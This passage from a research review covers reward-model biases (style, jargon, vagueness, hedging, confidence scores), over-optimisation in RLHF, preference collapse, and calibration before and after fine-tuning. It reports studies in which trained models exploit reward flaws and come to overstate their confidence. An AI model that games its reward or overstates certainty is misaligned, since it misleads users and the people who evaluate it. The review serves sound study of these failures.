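Mao and colleagues ran a similar test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. They kept each pair of answers but replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred near their original values, even though the model had trained on those pairs with their proper prompts. If the score mainly reflected how well an answer matched its question, the gaps should have shrunk towards zero, because neither answer now addressed the prompt.

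The prompt-free part of the score may reflect an answer's truth as well as its style. For example, an answer that gives a fatigue limit for an aluminium alloy that has none is wrong whatever the prompt, and a reward model could score it lower without using the prompt at all. Swapping prompts shows that the score comes mostly from the answer, but it can't separate the effect of the answer's wording from the effect of its truth.

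Mao and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns to use an explicit instruction in the prompt through ordinary training. They copied pairs of answers and their prompts from a preference dataset. To each copied prompt, they added a request for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever suited the answer that raters had originally rejected, and they reversed the preference to match. A reward model could fit both the original and the altered pairs by using the prompts, but a small one with a billion parameters mostly learned preferences that ignored them. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% when it trained only on the original pairs.

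### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness separately in 1,327 test items on chat, maths, code and safety. Each item has a right and a wrong answer, mostly written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced three versions of every answer, one short, one detailed and one detailed with Markdown formatting. A reward model passes a comparison when it scores the right answer higher, so guessing yields 50%.

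One example resembles the second row of the toy table. A reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's.

The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, and the other three in this table show how much the results varied:

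| Reward model | Right answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Style has a large effect. Skywork's accuracy is 42 points lower when the wrong answer has the richer style than when the right answer does. But when the styles match, it still picks the right answer three times in four, so it rewards correctness too. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of DeVilling's remark that truth carries no gradient. SOLAR is biased against the richer style, so preference training doesn't always teach a model to reward long, formatted answers.

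The breakdown by field fits the conditional form of the claim fairly well. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the Skywork model chose correctly only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in code. Its 95.7% average on safety implies at least 87% on the same kind of comparison. A safety pair usually contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, which is easy to detect, whereas a maths pair may contain two long solutions that differ in one step. So style matters most where errors are hardest to see. A field where errors are hard to see isn't quite the same as an unfamiliar field, though, since maths and code are common in language models' training data.

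Some developers train reward models to score correctness separately from verbosity. Nemotron-340B-Reward does this, but Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so scoring correctness separately evidently didn't help much there.

DPO has no separate reward model, but the ratio between a DPO model's probability for an answer and its starting model's probability acts as an implicit reward, which researchers can test in the same way. DPO models trained on four preference datasets averaged between 57.5% and 62.1%, while separate reward models trained on the same data averaged between 52.2% and 60.1%. DPO scored two to five points higher for every dataset but still made many of the same errors.

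The styles in this benchmark differ in length and formatting. A short plain answer can be as fluent and confident as a long one with headings, so these results provide little evidence about how reward models score confidence.

### Jargon, vagueness and hedging

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied features closer to the claim. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. In a jargon example, a statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". They then rewrote the altered answers to undo the change, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

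Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of comparisons. They differed most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of comparisons, and least often on lists. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices, so the models rewarded qualities that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

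The researchers looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The jargon itself may not explain this small advantage, because answers with more jargon could differ from the others in many ways. When the researchers isolated the jargon, people favored it less. A reward model can thus learn to give higher scores to a feature that only happened to be more common in the answers raters chose.

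Jargon is particularly relevant to domain fit because it makes an answer sound as if it belongs to a field. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to show wrong, so a reward model could learn that vagueness is safe. Rewarding vagueness fits poorly with the idea that reward models simply favour confident claims. The study didn't vary whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether jargon can outweigh an error.

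Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of tone in *One Bias After Another*. They gave five reward models identical answers that opened with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. One of the models ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, and three others were close behind.

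All five reward models significantly favoured a direct wrong answer over the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. Favouring a direct answer may be reasonable when the answer is right, but it is harder to defend when the answer is wrong, since a hedge at least warns the reader.

This agrees with the earlier finding that raters chose hedged answers slightly less often than plain ones, but the reward models' preference was stronger and the content was held constant. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that Zhou and colleagues found that reward models scored plain statements higher than ones with words such as "certain". However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models score the same answer higher when its numeric confidence label is higher.

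Developers also use chat models to judge other models' answers, and these judges have similar biases. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers that expressed certainty or doubt, with a larger penalty for doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't guarantee that answers admitting doubt will be scored more fairly.

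Fein and colleagues tested only hedges attached to answers, so their result doesn't show how reward models score "I don't know" when a question has no answer or has one the chat model cannot find.

### How training exploits the errors

A reward model with modest errors can do considerable harm, because training favours whatever answers score well. In over-optimisation, usefulness falls late in training while the reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

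In the toy example, the fluent wrong answer leads by one point in the field that the reward model can't judge, which corresponds to a preference of 73%. By the formula given earlier, a training run that reached its exact maximum would multiply the odds of that answer by 2.7 with β at 1, and by about 22,000 with β at 0.1. In the familiar field, the same run would favour the right answer even more strongly, so it could make a model more accurate there while making it more likely to give fluent wrong answers in the unfamiliar field.

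Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues detected over-optimisation by training a separate reward model on each half of the preference data. They then trained a chat model against the first reward model and used the second as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This method finds only errors that the two reward models don't share. If raters throughout the data disliked hedging, both reward models would give higher scores as hedges disappeared, and the check would show an improvement. Averaging the scores of several reward models, one of the remedies Lambert lists, has the same weakness.

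Even when a question is familiar, training can also push answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores are less reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared the internal representations of answers before and after RLHF. Answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward lay much further from the pre-RLHF answers than ordinary RLHF answers did.

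Some evidence links how much a reward model favours style to the behaviour of the chat model trained with it. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models and the chat models trained with them. Reward models whose scores depended less on style in RM-Bench's chat questions produced chat models whose results also depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, higher benchmark scores correlated with better chat models, but the correlation of 0.55 was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

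Training on preferences can also make a model right more often. Lambert notes that preference training alone improves performance in maths and coding, even though the reward is still a proxy. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model gained more than ten points when a reward model selected from its solutions, though that reward model was trained on correctness labels.

### Unfamiliar questions

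Reward models generally do worse on prompts and answers unlike those in their training data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* identifies this weakness as a source of over-optimisation. The paper's method keeps the part of the reward model that predicts text and continues training it on text while the model learns to score answers. This raised accuracy on several out-of-distribution tasks, which suggests that ordinary reward training can damage useful knowledge the language model already had.

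A reward model may therefore have learned something about a field missing from its preference data, such as beams, from its earlier training on text. In the toy example's terms, its fit scores for right answers in that field might be low but still above zero. The danger is greatest in fields that are rare in both the preference data and the base model's training text.

Mao and colleagues found that the problem can be large on prompts from outside the training data. An ordinary reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93% on RewardBench's easier chat questions but only 50%, no better than guessing, on the harder ones. Their method trains the model first on pairs in which the answers alone don't reveal which one raters chose, and leaves the rest for later. It raised the score on the harder questions to 59% and the overall score from 72% to 82%. Mao and colleagues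 acknowledge, however, that a real reward may not be a simple sum of two parts.

None of these tests shows whether style affects scores more in fields where the reward model has less knowledge. RewardBench and RM-Bench contain unfamiliar prompts, but they don't record the reward model's knowledge of each field. A direct test would use the same styles for right and wrong answers in both well-covered and rare fields, then compare how much style affects the scores in each kind of field.

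### Repairs and the bias that remains

One way to repair a reward model is to change its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature, so that the feature no longer predicted which answer was preferred. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but rose by about four points each on lists and flattering agreement because the repair overcorrected.

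Some newer reward models also penalise length. Fein and colleagues expanded correct maths answers from about 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below wrong answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Reward models therefore no longer favour long answers as a rule, although they still penalise hedging.

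Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) changed the training objective in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. Their method, PRISM, penalises correlations between the reward model's scores and several features at once, including length, tone and flattering agreement. The correlations with those three fell almost to zero. On RM-Bench, when both answers had the same style, PRISM's accuracy was 76.3%, slightly above the Skywork model's 74.7%. But when the wrong answer had the richer style, its accuracy was 46.9%, almost the same as Skywork's 46.6%.

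Near-zero correlation and below-chance accuracy can coexist because a correlation pools answers to many questions, while accuracy depends on how the reward model chooses between particular answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues make this point about earlier corrections for length. Ye and colleagues also don't include markdown formatting in their list of features, so their model may have continued to reward it.

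Fein and colleagues edited finished reward models without retraining them. They averaged a model's internal representations of hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes hedging. They then removed that direction before the model computed its score. After the edit, reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers higher where they did not. So the models already contained some information about their own reliability, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it. The same kind of edit worked poorly on flattering agreement, which doesn't seem to lie along a single direction.

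*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias in a reward model redirects the pressure of training towards other flaws, which can strengthen them. If the model can no longer use length as a sign of quality, it may rely more on formatting or confidence, which often accompany length.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by correcting several features together. It estimates how strongly a reward model depends on features such as length and confidence in a new set of answers, then reduces the relevant weights in the last step of the score calculation. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the study's starting scores for the same models are higher, such as 58.3% for InternLM2-7B against 45.1% in the original benchmark.

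The study also includes a harder test, built from users' votes in Chatbot Arena, in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The unrepaired reward models agreed with users between 20% and 51% of the time, with an average of 33%. The repair raised the average to about 51%. This removes most of the systematic error, but on average the reward models still do no better than chance on these pairs.

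Correcting a reward model for style can't supply knowledge it lacks. If the correction removed style entirely from the toy reward, both answers in the field the reward model can't judge would score zero. Training would then favour neither the fluent wrong answer nor the right one.

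## How preference training changes a model's confidence

Tests of models before and after preference training suggest that it has two separate effects. It pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 and 100%, and it can also teach the model to state higher confidence if doing so earns more reward. Reward models that penalise hedging don't necessarily produce overconfident chat models, however, and researchers disagree about how much either effect adds to those of earlier supervised fine-tuning.

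### Why training sharpens probabilities

The objective of RLHF, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Write π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for those of the starting model, often called the reference. For a single prompt, the objective is

sum over answers y of π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now define a third distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

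where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on the trained model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π*. The odds formula used earlier follows from this.

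Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A's reward is higher by 0.2. With β at 0.1, training to the objective's maximum multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11. The probability of A rises to about 92%. The increase is the same whether A scored higher because it was correct, because it sounded confident or because of noise in the reward model.

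The effect on calibration does depend on the reason. Imagine many questions like this one, each with two possible answers, and a reference that is well calibrated, so that its 60% answers are right 60% of the time. The same reward gap then produces these results:

| Answer the reward favours | Accuracy of the top answer | Average confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60% | 60% |
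| The right one | 100% | 88% |
| The one already more probable | 60% | 92% |
| One at random | 50% | 87% |

A reward that always identified the right answer would leave the model slightly underconfident. The other two rewards leave it overconfident by more than 30 points, although neither favors confident language. Real rewards fall in between, and training in practice stops well short of the maximum.

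Sharpening also changes uncertain answers most. The reward gap that raises an answer's probability from 60% to 92% would raise a 95% probability to just over 99%.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, but dividing the models' log-probabilities by a single constant, 2.5, largely fixed the problem. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, would lower a 92% probability for one of two answers to about 73%. Because it changes the probabilities without reordering the answers, its success suggests that training mostly exaggerated the models' confidence and left their ranking of the answers intact.

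OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The test used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Developers have rarely published such figures since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most later evidence therefore comes from small open models.

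### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace poor calibration to preference collapse. This occurs when a trained model favours the chosen answer more heavily than people do:

π(chosen) / ( π(chosen) + π(rejected) ) > share of people who prefer the chosen answer

In the earlier example of this collapse, a 60% preference among raters became about 98% in the model. Preference data do little to prevent this because most pairs have only one label. A pair that 60% of people would decide one way looks the same as a pair on which everybody agrees, unless the model learns the difference from many similar pairs.

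Xiao and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one answer in a preference pair will do the same on multiple-choice questions, even when that answer is wrong. They prompt the model to answer with a single letter and take its confidence in option B to be the probability of the letter B divided by the total for A, B, C and D. This measure compares the four letters with one another, just as preference training compares the two answers in a pair.

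This account is reasonable and agrees with the sharpening formula, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of collapse by training otherwise identical models with and without it. The researchers also chose four models that were badly calibrated after RLHF or DPO, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. The results therefore can't show how common the problem is.

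To repair the models, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the correct letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU, a set of medical exam questions and a set of elementary science questions. They then tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources, and on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark that they had not used for fine-tuning. These are the ECEs, written as percentages:

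| Model | Same sources, before → after | ARC-Challenge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.53 → 2.39 | 12.12 → 6.88 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22 → 3.79 | 8.52 → 3.31 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55 → 5.44 | 13.25 → 2.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10 → 6.51 | 13.18 → 4.24 |

Calibration improved without lowering accuracy, which rose slightly on the familiar sources and by two to nine points on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling did less well on the familiar sources, where it removed only about 40% to 60% of the calibration error.

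The improvement on ARC-Challenge is encouraging, but the benchmark is outside the fine-tuning fields only in a narrow sense, because two of the three training sources also contain science questions. ARC-Challenge was also easier than the other questions for all four models, and each model was better calibrated on it before the repair. The result shows that the repair works on a new set of exam questions, but it provides little evidence about fields the models don't know.

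Xiao and colleagues also consider when a model must lose accuracy to become calibrated. Their target is the most accurate model that could have an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than the target can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but a more accurate one must keep some calibration error. When they trained the Tulu model on the wording of the questions as well as the answers, its accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 9% even with a penalty on calibration error. This fits the theory, but the researchers cannot calculate the target's accuracy for a real model.

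Teaching a model the right answers to multiple-choice questions could improve its calibration on such questions regardless of what had made it worse, so the improvement doesn't show the cause. Changing the reward itself would provide stronger evidence.

### When the reward scores stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this change in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first checked whether reward models favour high confidence scores. They took answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

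When the two answers differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected one had a high score, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. The bias was weaker, but still present, when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the scores.

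The researchers then compared published versions of two models from before and after preference training. A Llama 3 8B model was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B was trained with DPO. They asked each model to answer questions and rate its confidence. The ratings covered a wider range before preference training and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

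Leng and colleagues designed two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model. It continues training an existing reward model on answers with high and low scores attached, using this loss:

loss = −log σ( R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low) ) − log σ( R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high) )

PPO-M trains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they express low confidence. It uses no correctness labels, so it relies on the chosen answers being better than the rejected ones.

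PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation of the reward. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining text, and then adjusts that score:

r = r̂ + w · ( r̂ − Δ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, Δ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. An answer that scores one point above average and states 90% confidence earns an extra 0.8 points. An answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 points if it states 90% confidence but gains 0.6 if it states 20%.

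The most useful comparison involves a control. The researchers ran ordinary PPO twice, first with prompts that never asked for a confidence score and then with a request for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. PPO-M used the same prompts as the second run but the corrected reward model. These are the ECEs for Llama 3 8B, in percent, when it answered directly without reasoning first:

| Dataset | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
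|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Grade-school maths | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

PPO-M has a lower expected calibration error than its control on all six datasets, while their accuracies differ by less than three points on each. Since only the reward model changed, this is good causal evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores makes the trained model overstate its confidence.

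Ordinary PPO without the requests did much less harm. According to the paper's text, it worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 8B the ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, because accuracy often rose. Assuming the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On the common-sense questions, that sum was about 93% before training, 94% after ordinary PPO and nearly 100% after PPO with requests. Apparently, the model learned to claim near-certainty when training included confidence scores, because the biased reward then applied directly to them.

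The corrections lowered confidence more than they improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. On the questions about misconceptions, the PPO model tended to give a confidence score of 10, and the PPO-M model tended to give a 9. AUROC, a common measure of this separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the PPO-M model in the table, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.61. A DPO version of the correction worked better. On maths problems that Mistral 7B solved step by step, it raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 and cut the ECE from 42% to 19%.

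The corrected models did about as well as ordinary PPO models on tests of general helpfulness, so models evidently don't need inflated confidence scores to do well on them. But Leng and colleagues trained only models with seven or eight billion parameters, tested them on standard benchmarks, and measured numerical confidence scores, which users rarely ask for. Their experiment doesn't show how much a reward changes the tone of ordinary prose, although the reward models gave hedged answers lower scores, which suggests that the same mechanism could operate there.

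### How much supervised fine-tuning had already done

An early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), attributed most of the miscalibration to causes other than preference training. It followed the base model LLaMA 7B through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then RLHF. It measured token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

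Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer training usually worsened it further. Examples written by an OpenAI model hurt calibration more than those written by volunteers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the volunteers' answers. Three rounds of RLHF then caused no significant further decline.

This is evidence against the simple view that base models are calibrated until RLHF spoils them, but it is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues carried out RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Their experiments showed that LoRA limits the damage from supervised fine-tuning, so it may also have limited the damage from RLHF. In addition, their reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers rather than from human rankings.

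More recent studies have mostly compared base models with finished assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports results for six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their average ECE on MMLU was about 6% as base models and about 19% as finished versions prompted in the same plain format. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, raised it to 22%. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training rather than the template, but any stage of post-training could be responsible. The increase also varied widely between models. ECE rose from 6% to 42% for the smaller Gemma model and from 6% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B.

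*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Zhu and colleagues. It argues that supervised fine-tuning naturally produces calibrated probabilities, while reinforcement learning and DPO damage that calibration. Supervised training minimises the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's. If 70% of similar examples have the answer "yes", the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. DPO instead fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, which doesn't require the answers' own probabilities to match any real frequency.

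One study trained Qwen3 4B further on seven tasks in three ways. The reinforcement learning run used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and rewarded correct answers.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.79 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration. The other two methods also lowered the expected calibration error slightly, so the experiment doesn't show that they harm calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute these small improvements to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so its probabilities were already sharp and had little room to get sharper.

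The DPO run also provides no direct evidence about human taste, because its chosen answers were the correct training labels and its rejected answers were randomly selected wrong labels or, for the maths and trivia questions, empty strings. The DPO model was still far too confident in places. In one group of its common-sense answers, average confidence rounded to 100.0%, but accuracy was 62%. Overconfidence can evidently persist under preference training even when the preferences concern only correctness, as the sharpening formula would suggest.

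The two conclusions about supervised fine-tuning are compatible because the training examples taught different things. Xie and colleagues trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question they used in testing, including examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were right. So did Xiao and colleagues, except in their test on ARC-Challenge. These data contain direct information about how often an answer is correct. General example answers, such as those Zhu and colleagues used, show a model how an assistant writes but contain much less information about how often its exam answers will be right.

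The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces fabrication also depends on which model is used for comparison. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues examined tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 was the base model, so the difference includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. In the same evaluation, the model that had only supervised fine-tuning made up information less often than the RLHF models did, so RLHF seems to have reversed part of the reduction. These rates also don't measure confidence, since a model can make up information less often and still present it too confidently when it does.

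### Probabilities and stated confidence can disagree

Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models trained with RLHF were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from their token probabilities. This result compares two measures of the same finished model, so it doesn't show whether preference training made the model overconfident, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that it didn't. If training has pushed token probabilities towards 0 and 100%, a stated confidence of 80% can easily be more accurate than the token probability and still be too high.

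*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) applied both measures to base and finished versions of three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. From base to finished version, the ECE of the token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of them, although average stated confidence rose in all nine.

The Llama 3.1 8B results on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, show how this can happen. The base and finished versions were both right 82.2% of the time, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2% in the base model to 90.4% in the finished one. The ECE fell from 33.0% to 8.5% because the finished model was overconfident by less than the base model had been underconfident.

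Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured stated confidence, and its ECE rose for all six of their models in the chat format. Their result probably differs from that of Proskurina and colleagues because the two groups asked different questions. Proskurina and colleagues asked for confidence in the answer the model had picked, which was usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, only one of which was right. A base model that gives 50% every time is badly underconfident on the first test and badly overconfident on the second. Higher confidence after training can therefore improve calibration on the first test and worsen it on the second.

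The conversational setting also affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models that had finished training the same answer to the same question, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the models' average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as their own, by 18 points when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

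Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be sensible in ordinary use, since a model usually gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. In the experiment, however, the researchers put each option in the assistant's reply, including those the model would not have picked. A model's confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. One prompt also used "your answer" and the other "the answer", which may account for some of the gap.

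This effect is the reverse of flattery, in which a model gives too much credit to the user's view. It shows that a finished assistant's stated confidence depends partly on whose answer it appears to be judging. The study didn't test whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training produces the effect, so it isn't evidence for either. Users can counter the effect by pasting the model's answer into a new message as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. In the MMLU experiment, this lowered the ECE by 18 points for confidence stated as a percentage.

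### Whether harder questions suffer more

The results from Proskurina and colleagues also provide a rough check of the third part of the claim, that the effect is worse on questions outside a model's competence. Their three benchmarks differ in difficulty, and all three finished models were least accurate on MMLU. This table shows the change from the base model to the finished one, in percentage points. The stated-confidence columns show how much average confidence minus accuracy changed, so a positive number means a shift towards overconfidence.

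| Model | Token ECE: ARC-Easy | Token ECE: MMLU | Stated: ARC-Easy | Stated: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.4 | +16.9 | +9.8 | +9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.8 | +21.1 | +13.9 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | +5.4 | +41.2 | +39.3 |

Token probabilities worsened more on MMLU, the harder benchmark, for every model. Sharpening would produce this pattern without a special reward for bluffing, because it changes the probabilities of uncertain answers more than those already close to 100%. By contrast, stated confidence shifted slightly less on MMLU for all three models. On CommonsenseQA, the third benchmark, token probabilities worsened by an amount between those on the other two benchmarks for every model, while the shift in stated confidence was largest for Qwen and Mistral.

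These comparisons include supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may account for only part of the changes. MMLU also does little to test the models outside their competence, since the finished models answered 60% to 72% of its questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

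## How a model comes to answer or decline at the edge of its knowledge

A model can learn when to decline only if its internal state differs between questions it can and can't answer, and if training ties its replies to that difference. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore the difference, and that reinforcement learning could teach the model to respond to it.

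### Correct answers that teach guessing

In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman compared a language model to a graph of facts drawn from its training text. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to use the graph. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to output a fact it has. Another example might ask for the title of the Han Solo spin-off, a film the training text never mentioned. The target answer, "Solo", is correct, but the model cannot retrieve it, so the example teaches it to produce an answer without having one. Training on wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold facts it has.

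The people who write example answers usually don't know which facts a particular model has learned. Schulman saw the same problem when one model is trained on another's output, and predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested the argument by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. This fits Schulman's prediction, but a habit of guessing may not be the only cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes other work in which a model that had learned new facts assigned higher probability to the answers from those facts, even in irrelevant contexts. Such a model could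 put a newly learned name in the wrong place without having learned to guess in general.

Schulman proposed first fine-tuning the model on data that includes examples of expressing uncertainty, challenging a premise and admitting an error, so that it learns how to do these things. Imitation doesn't teach it when to do them, so he proposed reinforcement learning as a second stage.

Schulman also saw why the RLHF of the time might fail at this. Its reward models learned from rankings, which don't show how much better or more correct an answer is. The gap between two scores therefore reflects only how consistently people prefer one answer, not how serious the error in the other is. Raters also often lack the information to check a statement.

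### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made a more general prediction. They call a question unfamiliar if the base model answers it badly even after seeing a few examples of the task. Fine-tuning can't easily teach the right answer to such a question, because the base model has no useful association to build on. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of answer usually goes with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess":

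blind guess = the one distribution over answers with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples

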